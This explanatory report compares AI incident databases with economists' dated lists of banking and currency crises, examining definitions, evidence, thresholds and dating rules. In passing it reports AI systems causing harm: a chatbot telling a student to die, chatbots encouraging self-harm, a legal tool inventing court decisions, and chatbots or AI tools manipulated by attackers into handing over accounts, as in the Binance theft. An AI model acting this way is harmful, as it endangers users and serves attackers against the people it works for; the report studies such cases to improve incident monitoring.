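# How to define and date AI incidents and near-catastrophes: lessons from economists' crisis chronologies

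## AI incident records and economists' crisis lists

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system plays a part in harm. In December 2018 a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. In November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) includes both among 9,001 incidents assembled from public databases. Economists have kept similar lists, called crisis chronologies, for much longer. A crisis chronology is a dated list of banking crises, currency crashes, recessions or other economic disasters, compiled by stated rules and usually arranged by country and year.

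With both kinds of list, two competent people can read the same year of news and count different numbers of events. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched two well-known AI databases for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or had failed to discourage it. For 2025 they found 12 matching entries in one database and 77 in the other. Six of the 12 concerned individual people, and the rest were safety tests and general stories about the problem. Removing duplicates and general stories reduced the 77 to three individual cases. The second database therefore had about six times as many matching entries as the first, but half as many individual cases.

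Even when a question is written down carefully, people disagree about which incidents match it. Mengesha and colleagues also asked people to judge whether database entries matched a written question, and measured their agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. The average between pairs of people was 0.56 for injuries involving self-driving vehicles and 0.68 for harmful chatbot conversations. Both averages are well below 1, though they are rough because only three people rated the first topic and four the second.

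### The AI databases

The 12 entries came from the AI Incident Database (AIID), which people edit by hand. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and an editor decides whether it describes a new incident, belongs with an existing one or falls outside the database. Ten articles about one crash should therefore become one incident with ten reports attached. Just 123 named contributors made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted, when the database held 1,460 incidents.

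The editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) reject many reports as non-incidents. The database's examples include headlines announcing a Chinese AI "prosecutor" (no harm had happened yet), warning about deepfakes in internet relationships (no specific case), and reporting that small changes to street signs can fool machine learning systems (nobody had exploited the weakness). Editors can file such material as an "issue", the AIID's term for an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected.

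The 77 entries came from the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, builds from news articles. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news intelligence platform called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. AIM takes the groups that have AI tags, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards the ones that look irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and if most of an event's articles point to a different label from the one it was given, the event takes that label. A model then compares each new entry with the ten most similar existing ones to decide whether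 any of them describe the same event. None of these steps requires a human editor. The overview gives the output as around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.

The two approaches produce very different counts. The AIID recorded 362 incidents in all of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), while AIM recorded 435 in a single month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*.

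The AIAAIC Repository, an independent public-interest collection, covers both incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that it held 905 entries in May 2024, compared with the AIID's 657. The MIT AI Incident Tracker draws all its events from the AIID. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, it uses a language model to label about 1,600 incidents by risk, cause and severity, and its developers have not yet finished systematically checking the labels.

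Allmendinger and colleagues merged the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM into a set of 9,001 incidents. The two human-edited collections, the AIID and AIAAIC, accounted for 2,872 of these, less than a third. The other 6,129 came from AIM alone, even after the researchers had screened out its hazards and merged its duplicates.

### Two definitions of an AI incident

The gap comes partly from how the databases gather news and partly from what they are meant to collect. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) is the AIID's current rulebook. AIM follows the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024).

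| | AIID | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| The event | An "alleged harm or near harm event" | "An event, circumstance or series of events" |
| The part AI plays | An AI system "is implicated" | Developing, using or malfunctioning AI leads to the harm, directly or indirectly |
| The harm | To people, property or the environment | To health; to the running of critical infrastructure; to human rights or to legally protected fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights; to property, communities or the environment |
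| If no harm has happened | Near harm is still an incident; more remote dangers are "issues" | A "hazard", if the event could plausibly lead to an incident |

Because the AIID definition includes the word "alleged", its editors can record a credible claim of harm without establishing that it is true. The OECD definition has no such qualifier, although in practice AIM also relies on newspapers.

The other difference concerns harm that nearly happened. Suppose a fraudster clones a relative's voice, and the victim is about to transfer money when a bank employee steps in. Atherton and McGregor treat this as near harm, so the AIID counts it as an incident. The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance in which an AI system could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so. The fraud attempt looks like a hazard under that definition, unless the victim's distress counts as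 harm to health. The hazard category therefore covers some of what the AIID calls incidents and much of what it calls issues.

The OECD deliberately left room for variation in its definitions, which experts and policymakers discussed for more than 18 months. According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, the aim was to give regulators in different countries common reference points while letting each decide which incidents and hazards to address.

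### The economists' lists

The best-known economic lists also began with particular questions, and the questions were not the same.

Gerard Caprio and Daniela Klingebiel produced an early and much-used list of banking crises at the World Bank in 1996. They compared the causes and costs of bank failures in dozens of countries since the late 1970s, and how governments responded. Because a few decades of data include only a handful of serious crises for any one country, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff's *This Time Is Different* (2009) follows banking crises back to 1800 and some other kinds of crisis much further. Luc Laeven and Fabian Valencia, whose list the International Monetary Fund first published in 2008, set out to record how governments intervened in each banking crisis and what the crisis cost. They have revised the list several times, including in *Systemic Banking Crises Revisited*.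 All three lists cover banking crises, but they differ on which ones happened and when.

The dominant list of recessions in the United States comes from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation. The NBER began dating business cycles in the 1920s so that economists could study booms and slumps using the same dates. A small committee of academic economists now chooses the months when each recession began and ended, and most people treat its dates as official.

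Robert Barro and José Ursúa studied economic crises to help explain why shares have historically earned far more than safe bonds. One explanation is that investors fear rare economic collapses, and testing it requires knowing how often collapses occur and how deep they are. For *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870* (2008), they searched more than a century of national accounts for very large falls in output or consumption per person.

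An author's purpose can shape how they define a crisis. Laeven and Valencia were interested in what governments do in a crisis, and government intervention is part of what qualifies a crisis for their list. That is reasonable for studying interventions, but it makes the list awkward to use for studying what happens when a government does nothing.

### Learning, measuring and triggering

People put lists like these to three uses: they learn from the cases, they measure trends, and they set off some required action.

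The AIID's founders intended it for learning. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, which introduced the database, takes aviation as a model. In its example, a small cockpit fire is an "incident" if the crew quickly puts it out and an "accident" if it burns someone. According to the article, decades of improvements prompted by incidents have cut aviation fatalities eightyfold since 1970. A list meant for learning should include cases generously, because a near miss (an event that came close to causing harm) can teach as much as a crash. Leaving out a case loses a lesson, while a duplicate does very little harm.

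Measuring a trend requires consistency instead. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes up three things: reporting propensity (the chance that somebody notices, reports and records an event), exposure (the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held), and the frequency of harm for a given amount of exposure. Only the last shows whether the systems are getting safer. Atherton and McGregor therefore tell researchers not to present AIID counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure and an account of who gets left out. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) is also fairly careful on this point. It sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes and describes the results as patterns in media coverage.

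A trigger is a stated condition that requires an action, such as a report, a pause or a payment. Somebody has to decide quickly, with incomplete information, whether the condition has been met, and often somebody else would prefer the answer to be no. Vague wording that an editor could accept becomes a loophole or a source of false alarms when it is used in a trigger. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, find that recent laws tend to define narrower categories, such as the EU AI Act's "serious incident", and leave the general term undefined.

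The interrupted voice-cloning scam shows why one definition may not serve all three uses. The case is excellent for learning because it shows how the fraud works and what stopped it. It is almost useless for measuring trends, because the number of interrupted scams on record depends heavily on whether banks talk to reporters. And if companies had to notify a regulator of every such scam, handling the reports would take up most of the regulator's time. A database could still serve all three purposes if, instead of applying a single yes-or-no test, its editors recorded enough about each event for users to apply their own cut-offs.

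Economists face a version of the same conflict. The NBER committee waits until it is confident about the data before announcing a date, which suits historians but doesn't help a government that wants the start of a recession to trigger extra unemployment benefits.

### Where the comparison is weak

Economists can check a crisis list against data on output, prices and bank balance sheets, which don't depend on anyone's opinion about whether there was a crisis. In 2014, for example, Raymond Chaudron and Jakob de Haan used the number and size of bank failures to re-examine the dates of four banking crises.

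AI harms have no common unit. The OECD notes that financial loss and the number of people affected may be countable, while reputational and psychological harm are harder to quantify. The set that Allmendinger and colleagues assembled includes the can of bear repellent punctured in a warehouse, the Gemini message, and a study which found that five companies' speech recognition systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Each counts as one incident. The bear repellent incident ranks first of the three by hospital admissions, but the speech recognition errors almost certainly affected the most people.

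Missing entries also mean different things in the two kinds of record. A chronology organized by country and year covers years without a crisis, so when Laeven and Valencia list no banking crisis for a country they cover, they are in effect reporting that it had none. The AI databases have no equivalent structure, and Atherton and McGregor warn that a lack of records is not evidence that a sector or country has had no incidents.

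The comparison is strongest for banking crises, particularly old ones. Reinhart and Rogoff often had no usable balance sheets for the nineteenth century, so they relied on visible events such as bank runs, closures and takeovers. AIID editors work in a fairly similar way from newspaper articles. The comparison is much weaker for recessions and for Barro and Ursúa's disasters, which are identified from statistical series that AI safety does not have.

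### The choices behind a list

Sidhu and colleagues list several questions about AI incidents as unsolved, among them where a near miss ends and an incident begins, when an incident starts and stops, and whether a recurring failure counts once or many times. Economists have had to answer close relatives of these questions to get any list out at all. Compilers in both fields have to settle the following:

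1. What evidence puts an event on the list. It might be a press report, a regulator's finding, a movement in a statistical series or an expert's judgement.
2. How large the event must be. The threshold is the size or severity above which an event enters a list or sets off a duty.
3. Whether to include disasters that nearly happened. A near-catastrophe is a near miss whose plausible outcome was catastrophic.
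4. Whether several harms or shocks make one event or many. The rule that decides this is the aggregation rule.
5. When the event began and ended. The onset date is the date that a list assigns to the start, and it may differ from the dates on which somebody discovered the event, reported it or entered it in a database.
6. When to make the decision. Real-time classification uses only the information available at the time, while ex post classification waits until the outcome is known.

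Anyone who infers a trend from the list or ties a legal duty to it relies on all six answers, even if the compilers did not write them down.

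## What evidence puts an event on the list

Economists have mostly used three kinds of evidence to identify banking crises: striking events such as bank runs, government measures to rescue banks, and the size of the banks' losses. All three are present in a collapse like that of 2008, but milder or more unusual episodes show only some of them, so whether such an episode is listed depends on which evidence the compiler uses.

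### Runs and closures

Reinhart and Rogoff identify banking crises by striking events. They record a crisis if bank runs lead to the closure, merger or state takeover of one or more financial institutions. If there are no runs, they record one when an important institution closes, merges, is taken over by the state or needs large-scale government help, and other institutions then have similar trouble.

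A historian can apply this rule to the 1820s almost as easily as to the 1990s, but it misses crises that nobody noticed. *Salient Crises, Quiet Crises* (Baron, Verner and Xiong, 2019) describes episodes in which banks lost heavily and cut their lending, but depositors never panicked, often because they expected the state to protect them. For example, Canada had no banking panic and only one bank failure in the Great Depression, so earlier compilers left it out. Yet one later study estimated that more than 40% of the loans at the country's largest bank were bad.

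Compilers who look for striking events also pick up panics that did little damage. In a later version of the same research, *Banking Crises Without Panics* (Baron, Verner and Xiong, 2020), panics without a large fall in bank shares had no detectable effect on later output or lending. Christina Romer and David Romer have pointed out that hindsight is also a problem, because a compiler who knows that a deep slump followed bank trouble is more likely to call the trouble a crisis.

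Old news can be read rigorously, though. Andrew Jalil's 2015 history of American banking panics covers 1825 to 1929, a period for which earlier historians had produced conflicting lists. Jalil systematically searched the financial periodicals of the time, including the *Commercial and Financial Chronicle*, for reports of bank runs and suspensions (banks refusing to pay out deposits). He applied one definition to the whole period, separated major panics from local ones, and counted seven major panics.

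Jalil's method is the closest thing in economics to the work of the AIID's editors, who also follow written rules to turn news reports into dated events. His job was easier because he was looking for one kind of event in a few publications that covered banking year after year, so a year without reports of runs was decent evidence that no big panic had occurred. The AIID's editors depend on the reports people submit, which can come from any outlet and cover anything from a car crash to a forged video.

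### Government intervention

Laeven and Valencia look mainly at what governments did. Under the rules of their current edition, *Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026), a banking crisis has to meet two conditions. The banking system must show significant distress, such as runs, losses or liquidations, and the government must intervene significantly in response. An intervention is significant if it includes at least three of these six measures:

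- a freeze on deposits, or a bank holiday (a temporary closure of the banks)
- significant nationalisations of banks
- spending of at least 3% of GDP on restructuring banks
- emergency lending worth at least 5% of the banks' deposits and foreign liabilities
- a significant guarantee of bank debts, beyond a higher limit on deposit insurance
- purchases of assets from banks worth at least 5% of GDP

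A country that took fewer than three of these steps still qualifies if its losses were very heavy, meaning that bad loans exceeded 20% of all loans, banks holding at least 20% of the system's assets closed, or restructuring cost more than 5% of GDP. This exception is useful for crises like Latvia's in 1995, when banks with 40% of the financial system's assets closed and depositors lost money, but the government did little.

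Laeven and Valencia (2013) require three measures in *Systemic Banking Crises Database* because several governments used both guarantees and emergency lending as a precaution in the wave of crises that began in 2007. A rule requiring only two measures would have counted those precautions as crises.

Government measures are useful evidence because they leave written records. Laeven and Valencia (2020), in *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, argue that their method leaves less room for subjective judgement than those of Reinhart and Rogoff or Caprio and Klingebiel. They are probably right, though they acknowledge that their numerical cut-offs are themselves judgements.

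The weakness of the list is that it partly measures how governments respond. For example, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in the United States in March 2023 after extremely fast runs, and First Republic followed in May. The authorities protected all depositors at the first two and set up a new emergency lending scheme. In Switzerland, Credit Suisse held 14.2% of banking assets, and the central bank lent it 168 billion francs, about a fifth of the country's GDP, before UBS took it over. Laeven and Valencia count neither episode as a systemic crisis, because the American guarantees covered only particular banks, emergency lending stayed below the cut-off in both countries, and neither government spent money on restructuring banks.

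Laeven and Valencia credit fast action with stopping the trouble from spreading. If they are right, a government can keep its country off the list by acting quickly and narrowly, while a country whose government delays and then has to nationalise its biggest banks is listed. Leaving out the first country is reasonable in a list of systemic crises, since its banking system survived, but it makes the list less useful for measuring how often banking systems get into danger.

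The latest edition also used software to find candidates, searching International Monetary Fund reports published between 2017 and 2025 for about 250 terms associated with banking stress. People then checked the matches against news articles and central bank documents. The OECD's AIM also starts with a software search of text, but people don't check the results.

### Losses in bank shares

When a bank's loans go bad, shareholders lose money before depositors do, so share prices can show trouble even when there is no bank run. *Identifying Banking Crises* (Baron, Verner and Xiong, 2018) assembles bank share prices and dividends for 46 countries from 1870 to 2016, many of them copied by hand from old newspapers. Reinhart and Rogoff had earlier called the relative price of bank shares a logical thing to examine.

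On their own, share prices produced too many false alarms. Baron and colleagues therefore combined them with historical accounts. They added a crisis that earlier compilers had missed only if:

1. the country's index of bank shares fell by at least 30%, and
2. there was abundant narrative evidence of widespread bank failures or bank runs.

They deleted a crisis from the earlier lists only if it had neither a 30% fall nor a record of widespread failures or runs. Many of the deleted entries turned out to be typing mistakes or historical errors. An episode with one kind of evidence but not the other kept its old status, so the method still relies on the earlier compilers' judgement in mixed cases.

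The 2020 version uses the share data to test how much panics matter. Baron and colleagues define a crash as a fall of more than 30% in a year and find 263 of them, counting each country and year separately. Even without a panic, a crash predicted that three years later output would be 2.9% lower and bank lending would have shrunk relative to GDP. A compiler who lists only crises with panics will therefore miss some expensive ones.

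Share prices are imperfect evidence too. Bank shares can fall for reasons that have little to do with banks, so Baron and colleagues compare them with the shares of non-financial companies. Their index mostly follows large commercial banks in each country's financial centre, so it can miss a crisis among small or provincial ones. Waves of American banks failed in 1920 and 1921, for instance, but the index fell by less than 30%. Laeven and Valencia rejected share prices for their list because many poorer countries have no stock market data.

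The different kinds of evidence often don't coincide. In the 2019 draft, Baron and colleagues report that only 57% of the crises on earlier lists came with a 30% fall in bank shares in the same year or an adjacent one. Presumably, some of the other 43% were minor, and others involved real trouble that the bank share index didn't capture.

### Shocks and official responses

In *Banking Crises and Crisis Dating*, Boyd, De Nicolò and Loukoianova (2010) argue that it matters a great deal whether a list of crises is really a list of rescues, and that many published findings about the causes of banking crises need to be re-examined.

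One model of banking crises separates banks' losses from the government's rescue. Banks take insured deposits, lend to entrepreneurs with risky projects, and hold government bonds. A "systemic bank shock" occurs at time *t* + 1 if so many projects fail that the banking system makes a loss. The government steps in at time *t* + *l*, once it has established that the banks are insolvent. If the government learns of the losses late, *l* is greater than 1 and the rescue comes after the shock.

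Nobody can observe most of these shocks directly, so the model's job is to show what they would do to things that people can observe. In its simplest version, total bank lending *X* is

*X* = (*pYN*/(*N* + 1) − *αB*) / (1 + *α*)

Here *p* is the expected chance that a project succeeds, *Y* is what a successful project yields, *N* is the number of banks, *B* is the stock of government bonds and *α* is how sharply banks must raise interest rates to attract more deposits. Lending, deposits and bank profits all fall if projects become riskier (lower *p*), successful projects earn less (lower *Y*) or savers become harder to attract (higher *α*). A severe drop in lending, deposits or profits is therefore a sign of a shock, whatever its source.

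Boyd and colleagues then looked for such drops in data on up to 91 countries between 1980 and 2002. They had no figures for total bank profits, so they used lending and deposits. They counted a lending shock in any year when a country's growth in real bank lending was in the lowest quarter of the whole sample or, in a stricter version, the lowest tenth. They defined deposit shocks the same way, using growth in deposits relative to GDP.

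Boyd and colleagues compared these shocks with four standard lists of banking crises: Reinhart and Rogoff's, Laeven and Valencia's, one by Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache, and one by Caprio and colleagues. All four build on Caprio and Klingebiel's original list, but they still differ a lot. For each pair of lists, Boyd and colleagues took every country and year that at least one list marked as the start of a crisis, leaving out those that the other list counted as a later year of a crisis. The two lists disagreed on 23.0% to 49.5% of these cases, depending on the pair. All four lists agreed on only 41 starting dates, although each contains between 69 and 84 crises.

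The main test was whether a shock in one year predicted a crisis entry in the next. Boyd and colleagues reason that it should not if the lists recorded shocks as they happened. Lending shocks did predict entries the following year, for all four lists and at both cut-offs. Deposit shocks were much less useful predictors, as the link was statistically significant in only two of eight tests, and weakly so. Depositors may react late, or may see no reason to react if the state guarantees their money.

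Boyd and colleagues conclude that the lists record delayed government responses. Their evidence fits that conclusion but does not prove it. They counted every year of a crisis, not only the first, and the crises lasted four to five years on average. A drop in lending in the first year could therefore "predict" the second year of the same crisis even if the compilers had dated its start perfectly. They also tested whether a bank's distress in one year predicted that the same bank would be in distress during a listed crisis the next year. This test, on about 3,000 banks in emerging and developing countries, gave even stronger results, but it has a similar flaw because weak banks tend to stay weak.

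Earlier studies had found that countries with deposit insurance had more banking crises. The usual explanation was moral hazard, meaning that depositors who know they are safe stop watching their bank, and the bank takes bigger risks. Boyd and colleagues found the same association using three of the four lists, but when they replaced the lists with their own measures of shocks, the association was not significant in any of four tests. Their explanation is that a government that has promised to pay depositors is more likely to step in when banks get into trouble, and the lists record a crisis when a government steps in.

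This is a good reason to doubt the earlier finding, but it doesn't show that deposit insurance is harmless. For the most severe deposit shocks, the estimated effect of insurance was about as large as with Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache's list, but less precise. In the data on individual banks, insurance was not significantly associated with either shocks or listed crises, so the simple explanation did not hold up there either. Boyd and colleagues leave that difference to future research.

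Another published study had concluded that crises are less likely where a few large banks dominate. Boyd and colleagues found no significant relationship in the country data with any of the four lists. When they used shocks instead, they found that concentrated banking systems had more shocks.

Laeven and Valencia give reasons to distrust lending and deposit figures as evidence of a crisis. Lending may fall late, or more slowly than GDP. If a country's currency collapses, loans made in dollars look bigger when measured in local money. Banks can also keep renewing hopeless loans at full value, as Japanese banks did in the 1990s. Deposits may hardly change if the state insures them. Laeven and Valencia therefore defend using government intervention as an indirect sign of distress, which is hard to measure directly.

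Laeven and Valencia also checked their dates against a simple rule that marks the year before a country's output shrinks and its lending growth slows. The rule matched 62 of their 147 crises. It matched 18 of 24 in advanced economies but only 11 of 45 in developing ones, where the underlying data are less reliable. It also marked 545 country-years in which they had no crisis beginning, although they say such extra hits typically belong to crises already on their list.

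Rescues are a poor substitute for shocks in a study of what causes crises, but a fall in lending is also a crude way to find a shock. Under the looser definition, a quarter of all years with lending data automatically count as shocks, and many of those must have been ordinary slowdowns. It makes sense to record the trouble and the response separately and let researchers choose which to use.

### The same evidence for AI

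People who track AI incidents have versions of all three kinds of evidence, in very unequal amounts.

Most of the evidence comes from press reports, which favour whatever is new, shocking or connected with a famous company, much as accounts of banking history favour runs. A chatbot that tells a student to die will make the news, but a hiring program that turns down slightly too many qualified people may never do so, because no single applicant can see the pattern. Such cases are the AI equivalent of a quiet banking crisis, one without runs, and usually come to light only if a researcher or regulator looks for them.

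Lawsuits, recalls, fines and regulators' findings are the AI equivalent of government intervention. Atherton and McGregor rank official documents and company disclosures first, ahead of independent journalism, as the initial source for a new AIID record. They warn that an institution can be authoritative about what it did and still be self-protective about who was to blame. But they do not treat the official act as a new incident. In one of their examples, a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates. The regulator's notice goes into the existing record, either as another report or as a "response".

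The AIID therefore already makes the separation that Boyd and colleagues wanted for banks, and it is worth keeping. Suppose a researcher measured AI harm by counting lawsuits and found more of them in countries with strict AI liability laws. The researcher might repeat the deposit-insurance mistake and conclude that strict laws make AI more dangerous, when the laws had only given victims a way to sue.

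Measured harm is the scarcest kind of evidence for AI incidents. No AI statistic works like an index of bank shares, which moves when damage occurs whether or not anyone writes about it. Mandatory filings come closest to such a measure. Since 2021, for example, the American road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, including some that no newspaper would cover. But filings cover only the events that the rule describes, and the company involved usually writes the first account.

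Even a perfect count of deaths or stolen dollars wouldn't show whether AI had anything to do with them. Economists mostly avoid this problem because a collapse in bank shares is a fairly direct sign of trouble at banks.

### How the AIID decides whether AI played a part

Atherton and McGregor tell editors to ask five questions before creating an incident:

1. Is there a specific event? One occurrence or a traceable series will do, but a general trend will not.
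2. Is an AI system identifiable? The editor need not know the exact model.
3. Did the AI system help to cause the event?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near miss, that amounted to more than a nuisance?
5. Is there enough evidence? One source or more has to back up the main facts, and the editor must be able to describe any uncertainty without speculating.

The third question is usually the hard one, so the guide offers a "but-for" test. The editor asks whether this specific harm would probably have happened in substantially the same way without the AI system. If so, the event does not belong in the database. The system's contribution may be something it did, something it failed to do, or an action that people had given it the power to take. The system need not be the main cause, and a person may have misused it deliberately.

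In the guide's examples, a legal drafting tool inventing court decisions counts as an incident if a lawyer files them, but normally not if they stay in a private draft. The database also excludes a case where a company's AI programme exposes employees' data through badly set access controls, if no AI component caused the exposure.

The test works well for a self-driving car that hits someone, but less well where AI makes an old kind of harm easier or faster. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write a convincing email could have written one without it, though perhaps a less convincing one sent to fewer people. It is unclear whether the fraud would then have happened "in substantially the same way". Editors can note that AI's involvement is disputed, but they still have to decide whether to list the event. Two cases from 2026 show how much can depend on that decision.

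### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (November 2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

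In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal gave a narrower account of AI's part. He argued that the only new element was the AI tool, which belonged to Binance rather than the attacker, and that the other steps needed no AI.

Four of the five questions look easy to answer, because there was a specific event, an identifiable tool, an enormous loss and plenty of evidence. Segal's argument reduces AI's role but doesn't eliminate it, and the but-for test doesn't require a large role. Thieves who had prepared for months might well have found another way in, but the test applies to this theft, carried out in roughly this way.

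How they hijacked the tool matters more. If they manipulated it into misusing powers that Binance had given it, the theft resembles one of the guide's examples, a support chatbot that an attacker tricks into handing over an account. If they stole an ordinary password and the tool happened to have access to the funds, the theft is closer to the badly set access controls, and an editor could reasonably leave it out, which would lower the year's total losses from AI incidents by $6.3 billion.

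### The strike on the school in Minab

The second case is far graver, but the public evidence about AI's role is weaker. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled military system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

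Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time of the strike. In The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

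Applying the but-for test here means considering what would have happened if officers had chosen targets without Maven. If they had relied on the same outdated intelligence, they might have hit the same building, in which case AI made no difference. But if the system let them approve targets faster than anybody could check them, a slower process might have caught the mistake. Amodei's point about the final decision doesn't settle this, because Atherton and McGregor include human operators and their working procedures in what they call an AI system, so a person's approval of the target would not rule AI out. Palantir's statement doesn't settle it either, because software can work as designed and still lead people to trust it too much.

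A compiler who required an official finding would have had no entry for Minab at the end of November, nine months after the war began. Under the AIID's more permissive rules, press reports citing officials could support an entry worded as an allegation. Naming Claude in that entry would be harder to justify, because Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to infer from business relationships which model was involved. An editor would need credible evidence about this particular strike, beyond reports that Anthropic's model was part of Maven.

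## How large an event must be

No one compiling a chronology would exclude the Binance theft or the Minab strike as too small. The hard cases are smaller events, such as a court filing with invented citations that a lawyer corrects the next day, or a currency that loses a fifth of its value in a year. Economists often settle such cases with numerical thresholds, and they have been fairly open about how they chose them.

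### Frankel and Rose's currency crash

One widely copied rule comes from Frankel and Rose (1996), in *Currency crashes in emerging markets*, who studied 105 developing countries from 1971 to 1992. Let *E* be the price of a US dollar in local currency, and let *d* be its change over a year, measured in logarithms:

*d*(*t*) = 100 × [ln *E*(*t*) − ln *E*(*t* − 1)]

A year counts as a currency crash if

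1. *d*(*t*) is at least 25, and
2. *d*(*t*) is at least 10 higher than *d*(*t* − 1).

Frankel and Rose describe the first condition as a fall of 25%. Because they use logarithms, the threshold means that a dollar costs about 28% more than a year earlier, or that the local currency buys about 22% fewer dollars.

The second condition prevents a country from having a crash every year just because its inflation is so high that its currency always falls steeply. If *d* is 40 year after year, every year meets the first condition but not the second, so there is no crash until *d* rises to 50 or more. Frankel and Rose counted 117 crashes after leaving out repeats that came close together.

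They call the 25% figure "clearly arbitrary". They say they tried other figures and found that the exact one was not important, but they did not publish those tests.

Other economists have picked different round numbers. According to Claessens and Kose's *Financial Crises*, Reinhart and Rogoff use a fall of 15% a year for modern currencies, and a cut of more than 5% in the metal content of coins for the centuries when people paid with them. Barro and Ursúa define economic disasters as falls of at least 10%.

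### Cut-offs taken from the data

Some economists let the data decide what counts as large. In 1995 Barry Eichengreen, Andrew Rose and Charles Wyplosz built an index of the pressure on a currency, which Lestano and Jacobs (2004), in *A comparison of currency crisis dating methods*, set out roughly as follows:

pressure = (rise in the price of a dollar)/*σ*₁ − (rise in the central bank's foreign reserves)/*σ*₂ + (rise in interest rates)/*σ*₃

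Each *σ* is the standard deviation of the item above it, a measure of how much that item usually varies. Dividing by *σ* keeps the most volatile item from outweighing the others. A month counts as a crisis if the pressure is more than *β* standard deviations above that country's average. Eichengreen and his co-authors set *β* at 2 in 1995 and at 1.5 a year later. Graciela Kaminsky, Saul Lizondo and Carmen Reinhart used 3 with a similar index.

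Culiuc and Park (2025), in *Currency Crises in the Post-Bretton Woods Era*, used percentiles to build a new list for the International Monetary Fund, covering 163 countries and territories. A currency has a "large depreciation" if the price of a dollar, again in logarithms, passes four tests:

- It rises by more than 15% in three months.
- That rise beats the previous three months' rise by more than 10 points.
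- It also beats the average quarterly rise over the preceding year by more than 10 points.
- At around the same time, the price is more than 20% higher than a year before.

To choose these figures, Culiuc and Park looked at months in which each measure was positive in emerging markets. They took the 90th percentile for the first three tests and the 75th for the last, which gave 13.9, 12.1, 10.5 and 18.8. They rounded these to the nearest multiple of five to avoid "a false sense of precision".

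Rich countries' currencies move less, so Culiuc and Park offer a second set of cut-offs for them: 10, 10, 9 and 15. They chose 9 because rounding to 10 would have excluded the sterling crisis of 1976. This is understandable, since a list without that crisis would look odd to anyone who knows British history, but it means they adjusted the cut-off to include a crisis they had already decided belonged.

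Researchers can even start by limiting the number of events. Claessens and Kose describe a study of credit booms that did this and ended up with 80 episodes.

### What happens when the cut-off moves

Lestano and Jacobs ran the tests that Frankel and Rose left unpublished, using monthly data from 1970 to 2002 for Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea and Thailand. The table totals their results for the 1995 index. The last column shows roughly what we would expect from the same 2,376 monthly observations if pressure followed a normal distribution (a bell curve).

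| Cut-off, in standard deviations above average | Crises found | Crises expected from a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 106 | 159 |
| 2 | 62 | 54 |
| 2.5 | 41 | 15 |
| 3 | 28 | 3 |

Raising the cut-off from the lowest to the highest removes almost three-quarters of the crises. It also changes which countries look troubled. Malaysia drops from 19 crises at 1.5 standard deviations to one at 3, while Indonesia drops from 17 to six.

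A threshold of three standard deviations is less scientific than it sounds. If the data followed a bell curve, it would pick out events of known rarity, about one month in 740, but such months were about nine times as common in these data.

By contrast, Lestano and Jacobs report that the results of Frankel and Rose's rule were not very sensitive to its cut-offs, especially the 25% one. But they apparently applied the rule to monthly changes, which makes it much harder to meet, and found only 11 crashes. Another method, which treats sudden moves in exchange rates, reserves or interest rates separately, found 95 crises in the same countries and years. Part of that gap comes from what each method measures, so a compiler who tests only the cut-off will understate how much the choice of rule matters.

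### What each kind of cut-off loses

An absolute cut-off, such as Reinhart and Rogoff's 15% for currency crashes, is the same everywhere. Anybody can check it, and new data never change which past events qualify. But it ignores context, since a 15% fall in the currency over a year would be a major event in Switzerland and ordinary in a country with very high inflation.

A relative cut-off compares an event with the size or usual behaviour of whatever it affected. Examples include Laeven and Valencia's test of restructuring costs of at least 3% of GDP, or a set number of standard deviations. These cut-offs make large and small countries easier to compare, but where turmoil is normal, only extraordinary turmoil counts. A later crisis can also remove an earlier one from the list. If the standard deviation covers the whole period, a huge crisis in 1998 raises the threshold for 1978.

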